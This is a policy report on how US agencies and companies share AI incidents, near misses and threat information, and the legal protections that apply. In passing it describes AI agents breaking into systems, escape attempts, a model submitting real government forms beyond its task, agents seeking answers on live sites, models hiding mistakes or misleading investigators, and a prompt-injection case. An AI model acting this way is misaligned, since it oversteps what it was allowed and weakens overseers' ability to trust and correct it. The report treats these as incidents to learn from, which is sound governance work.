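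Public reporting on the government's own center stops after February. In July 2026, the newest story CyberScoop had filed under the subject was still its report on Andersen's remarks. CISA issued a ten-page strategy in October, and Executive Gov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) summarizes its AI passages, mentioning work with industry but not the center. This is weak evidence that officials have dropped the idea, because the summary may have left the center out and the memo may still be circulating.

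Meanwhile, attention in Washington moved to the AI companies' own accidents. On 4 October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that how companies report incidents was a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Hoefer writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the process for AI laboratories to alert federal officials.

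The task force's meeting on 12 November came closer to the work of an ISAC. CNA reported that it discussed how to encourage operators of essential services to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. That discussion could lead back to the plan for a center, or it could produce a system for reporting to the government that gives little information back to the people who report.

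CISA would be the natural host for a center because it already deals with critical infrastructure operators. But in early November, Geller (2026) wrote in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussion of the task force had left CISA out, and experts told him this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure. CISA still had some part in AI policy. In October, it and two other agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during AI training. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term, but its capacity may recover. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* reported that at least 250 people had tentative job offers by September 2026.

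### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that did open

The government moved faster on a different kind of center. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the defense and security agencies. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The order does not mention an AI-ISAC. On 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and said that it was already taking in reports. Gold Eagle probably moved faster in part because it had a single lead agency and a deadline, while the ISAC proposal had three agencies and no date.

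Advanced models can now find many software flaws, and several teams may report the same one. The clearinghouse receives the reports through VINCE, an existing online platform run by the CERT Coordination Center, which handled the two shared jailbreaks of 2025. Software merges duplicates and sorts the rest, reviewers check whether a flaw is real and how much harm it could do, and the program's maker gets a chance to fix it. Gold Eagle is also meant to help distribute the fixes.

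An ISAC would handle different questions from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, such as who is attacking and by what method. If a hospital found an AI agent copying its patient records, Gold Eagle would be the wrong place to report it, because active incidents go through other channels, as Mondaq explained. The clearinghouse would instead take reports of the software vulnerability that let the agent in, since every other hospital with the same software has the same vulnerability.

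It is unclear who takes part. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that officials declined to name the companies and described them as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* described the arrangement as including developers of open-source AI models. These are different groups, since a company can make open-source software without building AI.

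Experts had mixed views a month after the launch. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris of Luta Security, who had reviewed Amazon's findings on Fable 5, thought a service that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she doubted that the CERT center had enough analysts, and warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a hacker who broke into a single database of so many unfixed flaws would get them all. Gold Eagle had begun collecting flaws before this problem was solved. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a White House official said at the launch that administrators were still creating a way to pass them on without leaks.

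The expected caseload makes the shortage of analysts serious. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reported that Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in late October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. If it received 200,000 in a year and software discarded nine in ten, people would still have to examine 20,000, or about 80 every working day. Gazlay argued that most flaws need no repair, because attackers cannot reach them or would gain little. He may be right, but someone still has to identify the flaws that do need repair.

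Firms also have to be willing to send reports. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said there was little detail on how the Gold Eagle program would protect a company that voluntarily reported a flaw. An AI-ISAC would face the same question, and the answer depends largely on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information that was due to expire in December 2026.

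### CISA's playbook, the route that exists

Organizations can already report attacks on their AI systems without a new center. In January 2025 CISA published the 33-page *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, named for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with companies and foreign governments. About 150 specialists contributed, and the agency tested the ideas in two exercises in 2024, one hosted by Microsoft and the other, on financial services, by the AI company Scale AI.

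The playbook has a checklist of what to send. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) lists a description of the incident or weakness, how the organization detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. Suppose a water company uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' documents, and one contains hidden instructions that make the assistant send customer records to a stranger. The company could email CISA a description of the document, the instructions and the assistant's access, with a Traffic Light label. The agency could then warn its partners or use the information in other ways the playbook describes. Participation is voluntary and creates no regulatory duties.

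The playbook covers security but not safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* reported that the playbook excludes fairness, ethics and safety concerns that involve risks to life, health, property or the environment. It would not apply if the water company's assistant misread a gauge and opened the wrong valve with no attacker involved, although that mistake might do more harm than the theft of the records. An AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative does not fit clearly into either category. The victim would see an ordinary intrusion and could report it, but the cause would be how the developer trained and tested the agent.

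CISA's route therefore suits attacks by humans, and it depends on an agency that had far fewer people by 2026 than when it wrote the playbook. In the debate over Gold Eagle, Stamos, the security chief at the software company Corridor, argued that the government should rehire the staff and rebuild those relationships before creating anything else. The playbook also refers readers to the existing ISACs.

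### A new center or the old ones?

The IT-ISAC made that case against the government's plan soon after it was published. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or customized malware. The government already has trusted ways to send sensitive intelligence to ISACs, so it could already share what it knows about AI threats. The existing centers discuss these threats with their members and with one another through the National Council of ISACs. They also know their industries. A bank and a power station may face the same AI-written malware, but the bank can shut down an infected computer in seconds, while the power station may have to keep it running.

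Meserole gave Congress similar advice. The IT-ISAC and the Forum both have a stake in the outcome, because a new center could compete with them for members, staff time and attention. Their argument still has merit, since a company's security team has limited time and may not share a finding at all if it has to send it to its industry's ISAC, the Forum, CISA and an AI center.

The comparison with phishing is the weakest part of the IT-ISAC's case. No small group of companies makes phishing tools and can watch criminals use them, but a few AI developers run the most capable models as online services and keep records of what customers ask. These developers can see an attack being prepared before any bank or hospital notices it, and the same model may serve customers in every sector. A center organized around one industry sees only its own part of the damage. This is the best reason for the government's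 plan, although it matters less when criminals run open-weight models on their own computers, where no developer can watch.

A new institution is only one way to connect AI developers to the sectors. The National Council of ISACs already links the sector centers, and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a private group of chief executives, keeps a two-way channel with them, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. A cheaper first step would be a small joint desk, staffed by the Forum and the council, that matches what developers see with what victims report. If the developers refused to send it anything useful, they would probably not send more to a larger center. If they did send useful information, the government would learn what a permanent center needed to handle.

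A permanent center would also need reliable funding. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, relied on CISA for much of its budget and charged its members no dues. CISA cut about $10 million in early 2025 and ended its funding that September, two months after the Action Plan called for a new ISAC. The center then began charging for membership. Small towns often need the most help but can afford the fees less easily than large states can.

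An AI center that depended on federal money could lose it just as quickly. The developers could easily pay for the center instead, and small hospitals and water companies could then get its alerts for free. But if six or seven developers paid for everything, they could press the analysts to hold back warnings that embarrassed them. Smaller contributions from many sectors, with board seats for the organizations that receive the alerts, would make that harder.

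## Could companies share near misses as airlines and pilots do?

ISACs warn their members about attackers, but a near miss in an AI test involves no attacker, and often only the company that ran the test knows about it. Similarly, harmless mistakes by pilots were once often known only to the pilots themselves. American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting such mistakes since 1976, and people who want one for AI usually use it as their starting point.

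### How a pilot's report travels

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

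The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in spring 1975. Pilots had good reason not to confess to the FAA, because it fines them and suspends their licenses. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role would keep people from trusting the program. It asked NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with NASA running it and the FAA paying for it.

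Anyone in aviation may report, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. For example, a pilot who turns onto the wrong stretch of pavement because a painted marking has faded can describe the mistake on NASA's website or on a paper form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing danger, they can alert whoever is able to remove it. They combine reports of the same event, choose some for closer study, and may phone the pilot to clear up a detail.

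The top part of the form, called the ID strip, has her name, her address and the date of receipt. NASA sends the strip back to her, deletes that information from its records and destroys the original report. Only a version without identifying details remains, so NASA can no longer give her name to the FAA.

The strip is also the pilot's proof that she reported. If the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license provided that:

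- she broke the rule by accident
- the event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it

The waiver therefore covers the kind of slip that a competent person occasionally makes, but it would not have protected a pilot who survived a crash.

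NASA cannot order fixes, but it sends alerts to the airport, FAA office or other body responsible and discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to repaint, enlarge and move an X that pilots could miss in bad weather. The public can search the reports that NASA has analyzed in full, and a monthly newsletter reprints instructive ones.

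In April 2026, NASA said it usually receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month and had received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports, so most reports are useful mainly as part of a pattern.

The number of ASRS reports cannot be used to measure how often something goes wrong. The FAA warned that many events go unreported and that some people report mainly to reduce their own blame. A rise in reports about one runway might mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots there have heard of the system. NASA also concedes that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented. Better evidence of its value comes from specific changes to which it contributed considerably, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against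 distractions during critical phases of flight.

### What nine industries suggest

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used existing literature to build a framework of seven dimensions, ranging from a system's goal to what happens after a report arrives. They then classified reporting systems from each industry and looked for common practices. They chose industries where reporting was already well established and did not compare accident rates under different designs, so their work is more useful as a guide to the design choices than as proof that any one choice saves lives.

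Reporting can help an industry learn or help the authorities hold someone responsible. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely does both, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest a separate system for each goal.

The main argument for including near misses is that they far outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, but if they are, a scheme that accepts only reports of harmful events would miss most of what there is to learn. Near-miss schemes are usually voluntary, though a law could require reports, and writers on the subject agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

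Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run compulsory reporting systems, while agencies without regulatory powers usually run those meant for learning. People trust an agency more if it cannot punish them. A regulator may also prefer not to receive many reports, because they can make its supervision look poor.

They call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They attribute its success to removing names from reports, a rule that mostly keeps the reports out of FAA enforcement, and the FAA's early work with the industry on the design. But copying the design has not been enough elsewhere. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railroads, but only 23 of about 800 had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Pilots and railroads both report to NASA, so having a trusted, neutral recipient cannot explain the difference.

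### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In July 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Nvidia launched an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. On 4 August the group published a draft plan for its reporting scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters and cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example to follow. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts the draft for public comment.

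Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) has the fullest account of what members would report to SAFE. They would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's computers without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it should not. These incidents would count even if the agent mistook the target for a simulation. Members would also preserve the evidence, including the prompts, a record of the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

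The draft has a deadline for each audience. The 72-hour rule comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the others appear in Axios' account.

| Who must hear | Draft deadline |
|---|---|
| Organizations affected by the incident | As soon as possible |
| Customers whose data was credibly exposed | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in a first confidential report | Four business days |
| The public, in a preliminary factual report where appropriate | 30 days |
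| An update on repairs | 90 days |

SAFE would then look for failures that recur. For example, if three members reported that test agents had reached the internet through a tool for installing software, SAFE could publish a test for that gap that any company could run. The drafters want SAFE to cover both open and proprietary systems and to be neutral, with no company or part of the industry controlling its findings. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

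The draft offers members no safe harbor. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, one of the drafters, told Axios the week it appeared that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. At that point, no member had yet had to report anything embarrassing.

The near misses also need a definition. Axios reported only that members would share "certain" ones, and companies can exploit a loose rule. Wei and Heim note that some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. With a similar gap, an AI company could count an agent stopped by a firewall as a successful test of the firewall rather than a near miss.

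Wei and Heim's seven dimensions show how far SAFE differs from the system that inspired it.

| Dimension and options | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who sends and who receives | People who work in aviation, to NASA | Member organizations, to an industry exchange |
| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety | Mainly security |
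| How far the risk has gone: hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses; an accident rules out the waiver | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement: voluntary or required by law | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, but members agree to report |
| Reporter's identity: open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then deleted | Confidential at first, but public if the member publishes its report |
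| What follows: sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter | Recommended controls and tests, and some public reports |

SAFE had made little visible progress by December 2026. When the Linux Foundation took over the Open Secure AI Alliance in September, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment. The alliance's next notable product was a set of tools for testing the risks of models, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) covered in December. There was no public sign that SAFE had received a report.

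The alliance also lacks the most important contributors. Microsoft and Mistral belong to it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not joined. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Mark Weatherford, who heads cybersecurity policy at Nvidia, was asked at a conference in October whether rivals would really share information. He said that success depended on the participants, and that hundreds of other companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. Those companies could report on the agents they use, but they could not explain how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained those agents.

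### Where the comparison with aviation fails

In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot judged the analogy with ASRS sound but noted that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, the public body that runs ASRS and neither regulates nor sells anything. Such a body is hard to find for AI. CAISI has no regulatory powers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the Fable 5 ban, so a developer might reasonably fear that a frank report would be passed up to the department. The CERT Coordination Center already takes confidential reports and is based at a university, but Gold Eagle may soon send it more cases than it can handle.

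SAFE also treats evidence in the opposite way from ASRS, which works from people's written accounts, the originals of which NASA destroys. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software around an agent, which records everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Crash investigators use flight recorders, and in the United States they work for a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. SAFE would both collect reports and investigate incidents, and its members would keep detailed records of events that might lead to lawsuits. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, argues that a victim's lawyers could demand these records in court. To reduce this risk, SAFE's analysts could examine the records at the member's offices and take away only their conclusions, though the member would still hold the records.

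#### Failures that do not repeat

Analysts who read about a faded marking can send someone to look at it, but an AI agent's mistake may not recur when an investigator repeats the test. At the 1.5 percent rate of escape attempts that Anthropic found in Opus 5.5, someone who ran a test 50 times would have almost an even chance of seeing no attempt at all. A competitor running a different model is even less likely to reproduce the mistake. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue.

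The agent's own account may not help either. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Investigators should therefore rely more on the log of the agent's actions than on its explanation.

This problem is smaller for lessons about an agent's surroundings. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer writes that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Other companies can learn from this without access to Anthropic's model by checking what their own agents do when a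 practice page breaks and whether those agents can reach the live internet.

#### Few senders, and rivals

Airline pilots file thousands of reports every month, so a report without a name is very hard to trace. There are too few frontier developers for removing names to work as well. Leaving Anthropic's name out of a report about the visa forms would not have hidden the company from the State Department, which could see where the applications came from. Investigators could hide more by writing only that a test agent had turned to a live website when the practice copy failed. That version would keep most of the lesson but lose details that might matter later, such as how the agent found the site. A company that uses agents but does not develop them would be easier to hide, because many others do the same.

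Rivals also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to share data about their models and training, which others may need in order to learn from a failure. Airlines were competitors in 1974 too, and United did not share its warning outside the company. ASRS got around this by taking reports from individual pilots, whose airlines did not have to join. The railroad system needed companies to take part, and few did. SAFE is closer to the railroad system in this respect, because its members are organizations.

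A scheme closer to ASRS would take reports directly from the engineers and testers who see agents misbehave. OpenAI has a partial version of this inside the company. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee may flag an incident in which a model departed from its instructions or safety limits, and the company's safety teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within twelve, with no timetable for complex ones. The first six reports included cases of models hiding mistakes, though OpenAI cautions that the reports do not show how common such behavior is. If employees could send the same reports to an outside body, it could see which cases the company had not published. Those employees would need protection from their employer as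 well as from regulators.

Some near misses become public without any reporting channel. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, gave agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to find the answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. They returned to the live site even after Trajectory redirected them to a copy. Both organizations published accounts on the same day in November, although no rule required it. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues that they were open because each was certain the other would publish. He admits that two reports are thin evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect. If he is right, near misses that involve two organizations will become public more often than those that stay inside one, and a confidential scheme would add most for those that stay inside one.

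### Agents that no developer can watch

Even if all frontier companies reported honestly, their reports would not cover what happens when businesses run open-weight models on their own computers. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should therefore extend to the whole supply chain, including the firm that turned the model into an agent, the cloud company that rents out the computers and the business that uses the agent.

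In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm changed its strategy as it moved from one device to the next. If criminals released something similar, the first reports would have to come from the owners of infected computers.

Matias and Zhang wrote in response to New York's new AI law, which identifies frontier models by the computing power and money used to train them. That test misses much of the risk from agents, because a modest model that can move money from a company's bank account may do more damage than a powerful one that can only answer questions. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently an agent acts, where it works and which tools it has.

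Pesticide reporting is a better precedent than aviation because the harm appears far from the manufacturer. Wei and Heim describe reports coming from farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and state governments. They also cite a European survey of consumers who had reported a faulty product, in which 81 percent told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told the authorities. People harmed by an AI agent will probably complain to the business that used it on them, so that business needs somewhere to send the complaint. A possible model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which gives people a single place to report oil spills, railroad accidents or suspicious ships and passes each report to the right agency.

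SAFE is stronger than the Frontier Model Forum on this point because its draft invites companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Small businesses would need a simple way to report, and Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that lowers the cost. They also want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. SAFE has such a conflict because its sponsors promote open models, and Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which distributes many of them, for $12.93 billion. If the reports showed that agents built on open models caused a disproportionate share of incidents, the exchange would have to publish a finding its founders would not welcome.

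## What legal risks does sharing carry, and what protects the sender?

SAFE's draft offers its members no safe harbor, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is a private contract that cannot stop a court or a regulator. A company that wants to warn a rival or an agency therefore has to rely mostly on general US law for protection. The most useful part is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress wrote it with malware and hacked networks in mind, and it protects some AI findings much better than others.

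### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. Sharing is voluntary. A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks an attack, such as a filter rule. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify any of these:

- an attacker's scouting of a system
- a security weakness, or a method of exploiting it or defeating a security control
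- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- an attacker's remote control of infected machines
- the harm an incident did or could do, including what data the attacker took
- any other feature of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

According to the US Code on govinfo, the government's publishing site, the Act now takes its definitions from another section of the same title. That section defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or the data in it. An action that only violates a consumer terms-of-service agreement does not count.

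Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by having someone check each message or by using software.

Two law firm summaries, Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) and Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), describe the protections the company gets in return. Antitrust law does not apply to the exchange, and nobody can sue the company for sharing the indicator. If it shares with the federal government, it keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege, and the information is exempt from federal and state public records requests. Agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity and a few other serious purposes, such as preventing deaths, and may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities.

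To be protected from lawsuits, a company that emails an indicator to the government generally has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The department passes indicators on to other agencies listed in the Act, including Commerce, which imposed the Fable 5 ban. If Amazon had sent its Fable finding under the Act, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had no right to base a ban on it. Officials might have replied that a way around a model's safeguards is not an indicator.

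### Three findings under the Act

The Act clearly covers patterns in how attackers use stolen credentials. For example, a developer might notice someone trying thousands of stolen passwords on its customers' accounts, always from the same group of network addresses and at the same speed. The addresses, the timing and the traces of the attacker's software describe a method of defeating a security control, so the developer can send them to rivals and to the government. It should leave out the customers' names and email addresses, which other companies do not need to recognize the attack.

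A jailbreak prompt is harder to classify because it depends on what the jailbreak does. If hidden instructions in a supplier's document make a company's AI assistant send customer records to a stranger, the prompt fits the definition well, because it is a method of getting data without authorization. A user who persuades a chatbot to write malware, however, has not broken into it. He has an account, and the safeguard he got around protects other people rather than the developer's computers. A lawyer could still argue that the Act applies, since the user acted "through" an information system and the result may be an attack on someone else's system. That argument fails for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, unless a court treats the refusal filter itself as a security control. The exclusion for consumer terms of service also makes coverage harder to argue, because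 an ordinary customer's jailbreak may violate nothing else.

A finding that a model gives real help with a pathogen falls outside the Act because the potential victims are people and a tester who simply asks the model questions has not defeated any control. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of dangers for which the government may use indicators it already has. The developer would have to rely on contracts and general law to protect the finding that could do the most harm if it leaked.

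### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force; the renewal also covered the first lapse retroactively |
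| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

The Act therefore did not expire on 30 September 2026. Trump had signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The February renewal changed only the expiry date, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes, so it did not settle how the Act applies to jailbreaks.

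Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* described the first lapse's effect on sharing as limited. That is weak evidence that companies can do without the Act, since many probably expected Congress to restore it. But legal protection alone is not enough, because participation in CISA's automated feed was already falling while the Act was fully in force.

Gold Eagle may depend on the Act more. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a July letter in which industry associations wrote that the program would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, and attributed that view to the administration. The Act partly answers Shane Barney's question about how Gold Eagle protects a company that reports a flaw, but only until it next expires.

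The House has passed a longer renewal as part of the annual defense bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, define AI, and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. That last provision would probably not help a company with a finding about a pathogen. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked long renewals because he wants changes to protect free speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027.

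Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on 3 December toward combining the defense bill with another stopgap, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The Act was then due to expire in eight days.

### Antitrust: what may rivals tell one another?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so lawyers are cautious whenever competitors talk. If Microsoft sends OpenAI a jailbreak and the filter that stops it, the antitrust risk is small. If Microsoft adds that it is delaying a product until March to fix the problem, it has told a rival about its plans. If the two companies agree to release nothing until both have fixed it, they have restricted output, whatever their reasons.

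Sharing technical threat information was probably lawful even before the 2015 Act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement concerned technical material such as threat signatures, not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. The statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. As a policy statement, it also does not bind private plaintiffs.

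The agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comment on new ones in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The antitrust debate over AI intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations between companies. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward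 offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the agencies should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation.

Ferguson and Amodei were mostly arguing about pacing, which is a much harder case than threat intelligence. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a particular sharing plan, a procedure called a business review. For joint safety research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce the damages a plaintiff could collect, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection partial. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

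Warnings about adversarial distillation are riskier than warnings about jailbreaks, which helps explain why companies have shared so little about distillation. To warn Google that someone is copying its model, OpenAI might have to name customers, and the 2015 Act does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists. OpenAI could instead describe the pattern of questions and leave Google to find the accounts. The companies should also examine accounts and decide whether to close them separately, because agreeing to refuse a customer together would be riskier.

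Leaving companies out can also create legal risk. If a warning shared among six members lets them fix their products months before Mistral learns of the flaw, Mistral could complain that its rivals used a safety channel to gain an advantage. The Forum's plan to admit outsiders would weaken that complaint.

### Export controls

US export rules restrict the transfer of certain software and technical knowledge to other countries. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and Google DeepMind is based in London, so a lawyer would worry about sending working attack code, or a model's instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, to a rival's whole safety team.

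The Commerce Department's controls on technology for intrusion software do not apply to disclosing a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to responding to a cyber incident. A jailbreak that yields malware might qualify for this exception, but biological instructions would not. The 2015 Act may also help with true indicators, because it authorizes sharing them "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

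Published information generally falls outside the export rules. This creates a bad incentive, because a company could have less trouble with those rules by posting a finding online than by sending it privately to five competitors. Meserole asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what companies may share under both antitrust and export law. Until companies have that guidance, a sender can reduce the risk by describing the method and leaving out the dangerous output, which most recipients do not need in order to test their own models.

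### Public records and closed meetings

If a developer tells a federal agency about a weakness in its model, a journalist or competitor can request the file under the Freedom of Information Act. When the finding is a cyber threat indicator shared under the 2015 Act, the agency must withhold it. Other findings are protected only if they fit a general exemption. The most relevant exemption covers confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that this includes information a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should get that assurance in writing before sending anything.

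The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives stronger protection to information about the security of essential services. Material that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security under the act is exempt from public records requests, and others cannot use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A water company whose AI assistant opened the wrong valve might qualify, but a developer reporting a pathogen result probably would not. States have their own public records laws, and California has exempted from its law the reports it requires from frontier developers.

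When the federal government sets up a group of outsiders to advise it, the Federal Advisory Committee Act usually requires open meetings and public records. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006, was exempt, so companies and officials could use it to discuss weaknesses in power grids or banks privately. When the department ended CIPAC in March 2025, companies lost a legal basis for these joint discussions. One-to-one briefings could continue, but they do not let a bank, a power company and an agency compare what they have seen.

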